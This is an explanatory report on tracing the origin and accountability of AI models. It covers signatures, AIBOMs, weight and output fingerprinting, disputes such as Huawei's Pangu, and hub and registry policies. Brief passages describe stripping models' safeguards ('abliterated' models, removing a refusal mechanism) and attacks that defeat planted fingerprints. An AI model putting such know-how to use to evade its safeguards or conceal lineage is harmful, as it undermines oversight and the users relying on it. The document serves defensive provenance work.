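Image and video platforms have several years of experience with a similar record, called Content Credentials. These are signed statements about how someone made and edited an image, including any use of AI. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, maintains the standard. Unlike an OMS signature, the credentials are normally inside the file they describe, so they should be harder to lose.

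Platforms often remove provenance records. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a single video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

Other tests measured whether platforms labelled AI content, which a platform can do even if it later discards the credentials. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found correct labels on 169 of 516 AI-generated posts. Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos and published the results in March 2026 as *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15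 of 105 images.

Some of these failures come from incompatible formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA standard, and Pinterest recognized only OpenAI's. Meta used another kind of metadata, which LinkedIn didn't read. A hub that supported only SPDX or only CycloneDX could miss honest publishers' AIBOMs in the same way.

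Few images on the web have credentials. By July 2026 IPTC, a standards body for the news media, had found them in 15 of the 6,845 images in its survey of websites, or 0.22% (IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*). Thirteen were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one was on an image that was altered after signing. The survey can't show how many of the other images had lost their credentials and how many never had any. For this reason *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a C2PA record "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent".

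Susser and colleagues argue that platforms could deter removal only by treating missing credentials as suspicious. Almost everything people post, including ordinary photographs, would then need credentials. This is the case in the last row of the signature table, applied to images.

A model's signature survives upload to Hugging Face because the site keeps model files as they are. Social platforms, by contrast, usually recompress images and videos on upload, which can unintentionally destroy their credentials. The nearest equivalent for models is quantization, which leaves many users without the laboratory's signature even if nobody intended to remove it.

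### Records among people who cooperate

Voluntary records are much more useful between parties that want them. NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC Catalog, so an unsigned file that supposedly comes from the catalogue is very suspicious. The calculation should use the share of its own models that the publisher signs, not the share signed across the hub. A company can also require an AIBOM and a signature for any model it buys, so a supplier that leaves them out loses the sale.

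Publishers who start signing tend to continue. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that on the three platforms where signing was optional, a file was about 40 times as likely to have a signature if an earlier file in the same project had one. This may partly reflect the kind of developer who signs, but it suggests getting started is a large part of the effort.

A cooperative quantizer can also let users check their work. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four repositories by bartowski, who publishes the full-precision weights, the calibration data and the version of llama.cpp used. With only this information, they reproduced one file exactly. The model cards omitted the precision used for each table of weights and a compiler setting that determines whether the computer rounds once or twice when it calculates a × b + c. After supplying these details, they reproduced seven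 of the eight files on an ordinary PC processor. The eighth came from an older version of llama.cpp, and they couldn't identify the settings used to make it.

None of the 198 popular repositories surveyed recorded all the details needed for such a check, and only 19 model cards named the version of llama.cpp. But the missing details would add only a few lines to an AIBOM. If the second account in the running example had recorded them, and helper-7b were still online, the company could repeat the conversion. An identical file would rule out tampering with the weights during quantization, and the company wouldn't need to know who owned the account.

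## Identifying a model's origin from its weights and outputs

If someone republishes a model without its records, investigators can still look for a fingerprint, a feature of the weights or outputs that they can use to infer the model's origin. They can compare the model's weights or answers with those of possible ancestors, or look for a mark that a developer planted before release.

### Comparing weights

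Anyone with two models' files can compare their weights, usually without running either model. A simple score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of weights, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A fine-tune and its parent usually score almost 1.

modelDNA, which Bin Adil and Aamir released in July 2026, scans models on Hugging Face this way. It reads weights at fixed positions, so any two models of the same shape give comparable samples. For a 7-billion-parameter model it needs 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes. It combines the cosine with other signals, such as how widely the weights vary in each layer, to estimate the probability that two models are related.

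Bin Adil and Aamir compared each test model with eight possible parents. The tool ranked the true parent first in all 13 scored cases, which included fine-tunes, models trained further on large amounts of text and a merge. It gave no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had stacked layers from a smaller model, Mistral 7B.

Quantizing a model does little to hide its origin. A four-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. But rounding to four bits changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does, so modelDNA can't always distinguish a quantized copy of a base model from a fine-tuned version. It also can't unpack some quantized formats.

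modelDNA can sometimes estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. If two parents have values of 0.10 and 0.30 for a weight and the merged model has 0.16, the second parent's share is 30%. modelDNA fits the shares to about half a million weights at once. For Monarch-7B, whose author had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, it calculated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. It still labelled the result "ambiguous", partly because two of the parents were very similar. The user also has to supply the right candidate parents. When the true parent of another model was missing from the list, the tool gave a grandparent a share of 44%.

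No comparison of weights can detect distillation, because the student contains none of the teacher's weights.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, calculate how likely a match is to be a coincidence. Their method starts with the embeddings, a table with one row of numbers for each token. The arrangement of the columns depends on the random numbers used at the start of training, and later training largely preserves it. The program finds the rotation that best lines up one model's table with the other's. For related models, each column lines up mainly with its counterpart, while for unrelated models the rotation looks random. The program then estimates the probability of such a good match between unrelated models:

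p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

Here n is the number of columns, and c measures the alignment, with a maximum of n. The factor n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, corrects for searching through every possible order of the columns. In one test, Zhang and Goldstein gave a small Qwen model with 896 columns a new tokenizer and blank embeddings, then trained it on 12 billion tokens. The retrained model still had a c of 325.9 against the original, which gives a probability of about 10 to the power of −20,806.

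Adding random noise as large as the embeddings' own values cut Llama 3.2 3B's score on a multiple-choice test from 54.1% to 26.0%, roughly the level of guessing. The alignment score stayed above 99% of its maximum, so noise strong enough to ruin the model still did not hide its origin.

A match means that two models share a starting point, not necessarily that one descends from the other. Two models trained separately from the same random initial weights would also match. Models trained on the same data from different initial weights did not match.

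Zhang and Goldstein also compared five methods on LeaFBench, a collection of models with known relationships. They set each method to give false matches for 1% of unrelated pairs:

| What the method compares | Has to run the models | Related pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| How the models' gradients respond to altered inputs | Yes | 37.4% |
| Internal activations on the same inputs | Yes | 63.4% |
| Directions of the weights | No | 94.3% |
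| Spread of the attention weights in each layer | No | 99.2% |
| Alignment of the embeddings (their own method) | No | 100% |

### Comparing outputs

An investigator who can only send prompts to a model can compare its answers with those of possible parents. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

1. The tester chooses random short prompts with no obvious next word.
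2. The tester sends them to the suspect model, the candidate parent and several control models that are not its ancestors.
3. For each candidate and control, the tester counts how often its next token is the same as the suspect's.
4. The tester accepts the candidate as the parent only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40%. The difference divided by its expected random variation is

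z = 0.10 ÷ √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 7.8

With ten controls, the strictest threshold in the test is about 2.6, so the candidate passes easily. If it agreed on only 41% of prompts, z would be 0.8 and it would fail.

Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, they found 80% to 90% of the derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the parents they named were correct. With more prompts, they found more derivatives but also made more errors, because the test picks up weak resemblances between unrelated models. On the larger of two benchmarks, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of derivatives found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of matches that were correct from 95% to 92%.

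The choice of controls matters even more. With four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the matches on that benchmark were correct. A medical model may resemble another medical model only because both learned from similar texts, and controls with no medical training won't reveal this.

These rates pool all the derivatives, so they don't show how well the test handles merges or quantized copies. A distilled student might pass the test, since it learned to imitate the teacher's text, but its score would look like a fine-tune's. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that whoever modified the model wasn't trying to defeat the test.

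### Planted fingerprints

A developer can make identification easier by training a model to give secret replies to secret prompts. Suppose the laboratory trains lab-7b to answer each of ten nonsense questions with a particular word, drawn at random from a list of 256. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 256 chance of giving each correct word, its chance of getting at least three right would be about 1 in 140,000. The laboratory could therefore still identify a copy with confidence after fine-tuning had erased seven of the ten replies. It could ask the questions through an API, without access to the suspected copy's weights.

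*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes a system that generates the weights for such a fingerprint from text. The fingerprints still worked after quantization and, in most models, after fine-tuning on two public datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical conversations. These changes are fairly modest compared with training on trillions of tokens.

Merging a model with unmarked ones may weaken its planted fingerprint, because averaging dilutes the weights that produce the secret replies. Distillation probably removes the fingerprint in most cases, since the student model's training data is unlikely to include the secret prompts. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a 2025 study by Nasery and colleagues, in which deliberate attacks defeated fingerprints that researchers had considered robust. A developer also can't add a fingerprint to copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

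### Family trees

The same comparisons can reconstruct relationships among many models. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) introduced MoTHer, a method based on the finding that the distance between two models' weights tends to grow with the number of steps between them in the family tree. If A and B are 1 unit apart, B and C are 1 unit apart, and A and C are 2 units apart, then B is probably between A and C in the tree. MoTHer first groups models into families by distance, then builds a tree for each family.

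The distance between two models can't on its own show which one descends from the other, so MoTHer also uses patterns in how weights change during training to infer the direction. Zhang and Goldstein's method can't yet infer direction or tell which of two related models is closer to a third. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to distinguish three degrees of relationship between models: independent origins, the same series, and a shared base. Bin Adil and Aamir have published a smaller map of 55 models with 116 inferred links.

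Merges and distillation are the main gaps in representing model lineage as a tree. A tree allows each model only one parent, but a merged model has several, and a distilled model would look like the start of a new family.

### False matches among many candidates

Suppose a test finds every true ancestor but gives a false match for 1% of unrelated models. If the company runs it against 1,000 candidates, including the true ancestor, it should expect about ten false matches and one correct one. A match picked at random from these eleven has a 9% chance of being right. To average one false match per 100 searches, the test would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

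The problem is larger for family trees because 1,000 models form 499,500 pairs. At the same rate, a program that linked every matching pair would draw about 5,000 false links, while a tree of 1,000 models has only 999 true parent-child links.

modelDNA made no errors in 107 comparisons, but its true false-positive rate could still be too high. If the rate were 2.8%, modelDNA would have a 5% chance of getting the same result, and it would produce about 28 false matches among 1,000 candidates. Bin Adil and Aamir describe their result as no errors at this scale, not as proof that errors are impossible.

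Zhang and Goldstein's probabilities are small enough to avoid this problem if their assumptions about unrelated models are right. Nikolić and colleagues instead pick the most similar candidate first, then test whether it stands out from all the others. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes naming a set of likely ancestors instead of one. The method repeatedly tests whether any remaining model is unusually similar to the suspect and adds each one it finds to the set, until none stands out. The set should include all the true relatives with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. The company could then investigate this short list by other means.

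### Qwen ancestors in NVIDIA's models

People often call a model American or Chinese according to who published it. Cisco, the US networking company, and the company VAIL tested how much this label leaves out. In April 2026, Cisco had released the Model Provenance Kit, a free program that compares two models' designs, tokenizers and weights (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, 2026). According to Particle.news' *Cisco Launches Open-Source Toolkit to Verify AI Model Lineage*, the kit was right about 96.4% of 111 pairs and missed four pairs in which developers had used extreme distillation or made major structural changes. Those figures imply that it gave no false matches.

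*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two kinds of fingerprint would reflect the different origins of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA's documentation names Alibaba's Qwen as the base of some of them, while others started from Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own weights. For one kind of fingerprint, Cisco's kit compared weights across 184 models. For the other, VAIL ran 1,159 models on fixed inputs and compared mathematical summaries of their outputs.

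For each Nemotron model, the team found the most similar models in the catalogue, 15 for Cisco and 100 for VAIL, and counted how many belonged to the Qwen family.

| Base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share, Cisco | Qwen share, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

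Both methods put the three groups in the order the documentation suggests, which would happen by chance in at most about 1 in 50,000 cases. The models with NVIDIA's own weights also behaved somewhat like Qwen in VAIL's test but showed no excess similarity in Cisco's. NVIDIA has used Qwen to write training data, which could explain the difference, but Chang and colleagues say differences between the catalogues or methods could also explain it.

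Individual models varied widely around these averages. Under VAIL's method, the Qwen share ranged from 0% to 54% among models based on Qwen, and from 1% to 38% among those with NVIDIA's own weights. An investigator therefore couldn't reliably tell from this share whether a particular Nemotron model descended from Qwen. Several of the models are also close variants of each other, so the evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests.

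Cisco's blog post about the study says that a model's publisher and country don't reliably predict its technical lineage. NVIDIA's documentation already showed this for Nemotron. The fingerprints add evidence that traces of the ancestry survive further training, which would help identify a model's ancestor if another publisher didn't disclose it. Chang and colleagues point out that similarity alone doesn't prove descent, and that an ancestor's developer doesn't necessarily have access to the new model or control over it.

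### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, which it said it had trained on 13 trillion tokens. A few days later, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) presents the group's analysis.

The group calculated how widely the weights vary in each of four tables in every attention layer, the part of a model that relates words to each other. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gives four curves for each model. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models tested had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

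Yoon and colleagues also examined known derivatives, whose curves closely followed their parents'. One was a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had made by expanding an ordinary model, as the researchers suspected Huawei had done with Qwen. Pangu's other internal layers also resembled Qwen's.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on July 5, saying Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). It acknowledged referring to other open-source code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Shared code could explain a similar design, but it would less easily explain such similar weights.

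The main weakness of HonestAGI's evidence was that it compared only twelve models. That gives 66 pairs, too few to show how often the correlation between unrelated models exceeds 0.9. Some pairs within the Qwen family also reached 0.9, so similar training methods might produce a high correlation without one model inheriting the other's weights. Each curve also reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers, one per layer.

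On the other hand, this method found 99.2% of related pairs in Zhang and Goldstein's later comparison. They still list Pangu as a model of unclear origin. Someone deleted the analysis from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could rerun the analysis during the dispute. The evidence makes a common origin more likely but doesn't prove it.

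### Accusations and confirmations in 2026

A similar accusation in South Korea turned out to be based on a statistical mistake. The government was running a contest for models that Korean companies had trained from scratch. On January 1, 2026, the head of Sionic AI claimed that Upstage, one of the contestants, had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. He had compared the models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the values passing between layers, and found very high cosine similarity.

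These weights are nearly all positive, so almost any two models have a high cosine similarity. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) score 0.99, although one list rises while the other falls. Subtracting each list's average first gives the correlation, which is −1. When Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* made this correction, the similarity between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01, while a real fine-tune of GLM stayed at about 1.0. Before the correction, an unrelated Microsoft model had also scored 0.99 against both Solar and GLM.

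The day after the accusation, Upstage had disclosed training logs and checkpoints at a briefing, Digital Today reports. About 70 officials and people from the industry attended, and another 2,000 watched online. Upstage could defend itself quickly because it had kept records of the training run. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* describes how the dispute ended.

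Another contestant, Naver Cloud, did use part of a Chinese model. Newsspace (2026) describes an analysis that found a cosine similarity of 99.51% between the vision encoders, which process images, in Naver's model and Qwen. The correlation was at least 98.98%, so the mistake in the Upstage case can't explain the match. In The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, Naver called the encoder a kind of tool and said it could later switch to its own. On January 15 the science ministry disqualified Naver for failing the contest's originality requirement, while Upstage advanced (The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026)).

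Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 was the most clearly confirmed case of an undisclosed base model in 2026, and it was discovered without fingerprinting. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn intercepted a request from Cursor's coding program and saw that the name of the model behind Composer 2 included "kimi-k2p5". Cursor confirmed the use of Kimi K2.5 within hours, and a co-founder called the failure to disclose it a mistake. Cursor employee Lee Robinson said that roughly a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining came from the base model, according to The Decoder.

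### The origin of the company's file

In the running example, the company could compare the four-bit file in its app with known base models. If lab-7b matched far better than the others, it would be the file's likely ancestor, even if both anonymous accounts had removed every record. The company could then read the laboratory's AIBOM and test lab-7b for the same fault.

If helper-7b was still online, it should match the file even more closely than lab-7b does. But if anon-tuner had deleted it and nobody had kept a copy or a fingerprint, the company would know only that somebody had probably changed lab-7b. Comparing the file with lab-7b wouldn't show whether the fault came from the fine-tune or the quantization. Even a perfect match with helper-7b would identify only the account that published it, because the weights contain no evidence of who was using that account.

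## Anonymous modifiers, model hubs and who can be held to account

Suppose the company in the running example traces the fault in its app to helper-7b, and from there to the account anon-tuner. It writes to the account and gets no reply. The company now knows where the fault came from, but nobody has to explain the fine-tune, correct it or pay for the damage.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they have to be possible but need not occur.

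Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but his definition of accountability also fits the South Korean contest for models trained from scratch. Upstage answered a rival's accusation by showing officials its training logs, and the science ministry could have disqualified the company, whereas Anon-tuner does not answer to any such forum.

Traceability, the ability to follow a model back to its makers, identifies at most the actor in this relationship. For helper-7b, it gives only an account name. Bovens makes a similar point about transparency, which can give a forum the information it needs but doesn't guarantee that any forum will examine it. The laboratory would be transparent but not accountable if it published a complete AIBOM for lab-7b and ignored every question about it.

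### Four grades of identity

The company's options depend on how firmly the records connect helper-7b to a person.

| Grade | What the company learns | What it can do about the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No signature | The name of an account on the hub | Complain to the hub |
| Throwaway key | Which other files have the same signer, if there are any | Block the key |
| Lasting pseudonym | The signer's earlier models and reputation | Ask for an explanation, and warn other users if none comes |
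| Verified legal identity | The name of a person or an organization | Complain to a regulator or sue |

A throwaway key or account is easy to replace. On November 24, 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a fake Llama model whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published another malicious model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day. The security company JFrog learned something about the operator only because the program had run on the machine that built it and uploaded that machine's secrets. An AI agent had done the work, so taking a new name required almost no effort from the operator.

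The owner of a lasting pseudonym has a reputation to lose. The account bartowski, for example, has several popular repositories of quantized models and would probably lose users if somebody found a backdoor in one. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) notes that engineers can use provenance to judge a component by its supplier's reputation.

Reputation restrains a publisher only if its users dislike what it did. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a model by an account called Audnai, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The model's name advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber", meaning Audnai had stripped out its safeguards. In November the account still offered several other models it described as abliterated or unrestricted. A removal may even improve Audnai's reputation among users who want such models.

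If the company had anon-tuner's verified legal identity, it could sue. It would still have to prove that the fine-tune caused the fault and that anon-tuner was to blame. Anon-tuner might also live abroad or be unable to pay.

Sigstore's login-based identity can fall into any of the last three grades, depending on the account behind it. If anon-tuner signed helper-7b with a new account at a free email service, the certificate would be no better than a throwaway key. If it used the same account for years, the account would become a lasting pseudonym. IBM's signing address comes closer to a legal identity because IBM controls the domain, though it identifies the company, not an employee. A login provider may also have a phone number or payment details for an account, which a court could order it to disclose, but the certificate doesn't include them.

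### The case for verified identity and the objections

A hub could require every publisher to prove a legal identity, for example with a passport or a company registration. Anon-tuner could then no longer escape a ban by opening another account, and the owner of the private forum whose conversations it copied would have somebody to sue. The prospect of a lawsuit might have stopped anon-tuner from using the conversations. The hub could still display the pseudonym and disclose the legal identity only under a court order.

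One objection is privacy, because a hub that collected passports would have to protect them, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face earlier in 2026. A list linking pseudonyms to legal names would attract more thieves than model files that anyone can download. The hub could instead have an outside identity service check the documents and confirm only that the publisher is a real person without a second account. A thief would then have to break into both organizations to match names with pseudonyms, although the information would still exist.

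An identity rule could also discourage legitimate research. People who study how safeguards fail sometimes need to share models without them. A 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a small part of a model's internal machinery made it much more willing to answer harmful requests. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about such models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, argues that removing them doesn't mean people will misuse the result. Someone might also want to publish a model that discusses subjects their government has banned.

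In the United States, the requirement could face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections.

Exempting models with few downloads would reduce the burden on researchers. Only about 3% of the models that Erfan and colleagues counted on Hugging Face had more than 100 downloads, so a rule that applied only above that number would exempt the rest. Exempting these models and keeping publishers' names confidential would address most of the concern about research, but it wouldn't help a publisher whose government could order the hub to reveal their name.

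False identities are harder to deal with. An uploader could buy somebody else's documents, stay below the download limit by publishing many copies, or steal an established account. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used a maintainer's stolen account or publishing token to release malicious software. In March 2026, for example, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript component, from its lead maintainer's account.

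Santos-Grueiro identified or inferred the publishing account for 21 of the malicious releases. Every one came from an account that had published the package before, so a warning about new publishers would not have flagged any of them. Verified identity would have been harmful in one respect, because the records would have shown the legal name of an innocent maintainer. An identity rule is more useful against uploaders like the one JFrog found, who depend on a supply of new accounts, because it makes each account harder to obtain, even if some people get around it.

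Publishers could also move to another hub, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or to a file-sharing network. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so their developers don't need an American hub. But Huang (2026) writes in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face to find and run models. The company in the running example would have been much less likely to find helper-7b's quantized copy on a file-sharing network, and more likely to be suspicious of it there. Someone looking for a model without safeguards would follow it to the new site. Verified identity would therefore do more to protect companies choosing a model than to stop people who want a dangerous one.

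### What a hub can check

The hub can identify the account that uploaded helper-7b, and it controls what users see and download. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once developers publish weights, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A large hub is also a chokepoint for ordinary users because of its control over what they see and download.

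| Measure | Stage | Effect on helper-7b | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the publisher's signature | Upload | The hub rejects a signature that doesn't match the files | Anon-tuner can leave the model unsigned |
| Sign the files the hub received | Upload | Users can prove which account uploaded them | The account may be a throwaway |
| Require a declared base model | Upload | Anon-tuner has to name a parent | It can name the wrong one |
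| Warn about unsigned files | Display and download | Users see that nobody has signed the model | Nearly every model gets the warning |
| Remove the model and its derivatives | After a complaint | New users can't get it from the hub | Existing copies still work |

A hub's own signature would let users check which hub distributed a model, which a publisher's signature does not. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) observes that most software registries, the sites that distribute software packages, let users check who built a package but not which registry distributed it. Of the registries it compares, only NuGet and Hex.pm also provide a registry signature. NuGet's is optional, and by default nothing enforces it during installation.

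The developer ralphbean proposes something similar for models in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, an issue on the model-signing project's page. The producer would put its signature, AIBOM and provenance in one file. The hub would add a signature over the model files it received, and a company that downloaded the model could add its own security and quality results. Software in the company's data centre would then check for the required signatures before running the model.

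If the hub also logged its signature publicly, anon-tuner could delete helper-7b's page but not the evidence that its account had uploaded those files on a given date. The hub would have to describe the signature carefully, because users might take it as approval of the model. Downstream companies could also remove records they didn't want. If the producer's signature covered the AIBOM and the provenance as well as the weights, a company that removed either would have to remove the signature too.

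The hub can check a declared base model better than most users can. It has the weights of both models and could compare them automatically with a tool like modelDNA. If anon-tuner named an unrelated parent, the hub could ask for a correction before publishing the model. Some honest publishers would fail the test because they had heavily modified the base model, so a person would have to review the disputed cases.

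A warning on every unsigned file would be almost useless at present. So few publishers sign that a missing signature is little evidence that a model is bad, and people would soon learn to ignore a notice that appeared on nearly every page. A hub could start by warning only when an account that normally signs releases an unsigned model, such as a laboratory that had signed its last ten.

To remove helper-7b's derivatives, the hub would follow the base_model links to the second account's quantized copy. If that account had not declared a parent, the hub would need a fingerprint to find the copy. Removal could hurt people who had done nothing wrong. A popular model can have more than a hundred descendants, and a fault in it may not survive in all of them. Before removing any, the hub could put a notice on each derivative's page and give its publisher time to test it.

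### What the hubs do now

Hugging Face lets publishers sign models but doesn't require it. When ralphbean wrote the proposal, the site had no feature for signing the uploads it received. Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. The company has enforced its policy unevenly, removing Audnai's model but leaving others that were also advertised for cyberattacks, and it didn't answer questions about why. A model without safeguards doesn't necessarily break the policy, so Hugging Face has to judge what the publisher designed it for.

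Kaggle's automatic signing prototype addresses impersonation. OpenSSF describes access controls that let only authorized users sign for an organization, so a stranger couldn't sign a model as Meta. But the prototype would do little about anonymity. The hub would sign helper-7b under anon-tuner's login, and the model's page would have the same "signed" status as a laboratory's model.

NVIDIA signs the models it publishes itself, so it knows who published them. If it completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will face a different problem, because strangers upload most of the models there. The companies agreed on a price of $12.93 billion in September 2026, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promises that Hugging Face will remain open to every model builder.

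### Attestations on PyPI and npm

PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript packages, have more experience with records of this kind than model hubs do. Npm introduced provenance attestations in 2023, and PyPI followed in 2024. Like a Sigstore signature on a model, a package's attestation names a login identity, usually that of an automated workflow.

PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of files uploaded over the previous year, roughly 660,000 of 3.9 million, had an attestation. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found a lower share among packages across PyPI, npm and two other registries, with attestations on the latest release of between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. The many abandoned packages in registries lower this share. Among npm packages that release new versions regularly, Santos-Grueiro found provenance on 51.4%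 of the popular ones and 25.9% of a random sample.

Defaults probably account for much of the growth. In 2016, when PyPI still relied on PGP, only about 4% of its projects listed a signature, according to research that Schorlemmer and colleagues cite. PyPI's official publishing workflow now creates attestations by default, as Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains, so most developers who already used the workflow didn't have to change anything. Kaggle's prototype takes the same approach to models.

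Far fewer people check the records. *PEP 740*, the standard behind PyPI's attestations, makes no recommendation about requiring them or having installers verify them. The popular installers pip and uv don't check them automatically, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*. Developers mostly have to notice a changed publisher themselves when they review a project's dependency list.

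*An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024) found the same imbalance in companies. Every organization in the study signed its finished products. Only three interviewees, from two organizations, reported verifying their own contributors' signatures, and nobody verified those of outside contributors.

The best measurements of automatic checking come from pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages. Since November 2025, its users have been able to turn on a rule that rejects any release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned the rule on, and 37.1% of them made exceptions for some releases.

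The rule sometimes blocks legitimate releases. With it on, 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages wouldn't install. Fourteen of those failures came from a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, without provenance. A release from a stolen account could have lacked provenance in the same way.

The rule also misses most attacks, because it needs earlier evidence for comparison and only 289 of 1,654 attacked packages (17.5%) had any. In the 12 reconstructed attacks, it would have flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases, and the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence of their own. A model hub with such a rule could notice an unsigned upload to a laboratory's account, but if helper-7b was anon-tuner's first model, the hub would have nothing to compare it with.

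Waiting a day before installing anything new would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases, with no need to check anyone's identity, because most disappeared from the registries within hours. Waiting is less promising for models, because researchers can often recognize a password-stealing program quickly, while the company in the running example took months to notice the fault.

Attestations helped somewhat in the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, an image-recognition package. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* cites the incident as evidence that the work on attestations was producing results. Attackers used a stolen publishing token to upload two of the malicious releases, which lacked the usual attestation. Two others had gone through the project's own workflow, so checking for a missing attestation wouldn't have caught them.

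Solarin and colleagues also tested whether attestations help outsiders rebuild a package from its source code. Packages with attestations were much easier to rebuild, but mainly because their developers had better habits. When the team rebuilt the same packages with and without the attestation data, the data raised the success rate by at most 3.6 percentage points. Signed models may likewise be better documented than unsigned ones for reasons other than the signature. A company choosing a model could still treat a signature as evidence of a careful publisher, at least until careless publishers start signing automatically.

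### Holding the last identified party responsible

If nobody can find anon-tuner, responsibility could fall on the last party in the chain with a known legal identity. In the running example, that party is the company, which chose the model, shipped it in an app and presumably earned money from it. If a user downloaded helper-7b directly, that party would be the hub.

The rule gives an injured user somebody to question and, if necessary, sue. It also gives that party a reason to be careful. Suppose the quantized copy has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would cause $1 million in damage, and tests costing $20,000 would catch such a fault half the time. The tests would prevent $25,000 of damage on average, so a company that had to pay for the damage would gain $5,000 on average by testing. If its users bore the loss instead, the company would have no financial reason to test.

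The company could also avoid models from unknown publishers, or accept them only with an attestation from a service like TrainCo. If enough companies did this, anonymous modifiers who wanted commercial users would have a reason to build a lasting pseudonym or identify themselves. The rule might achieve some of the aims of an identity requirement without hubs collecting identity documents.

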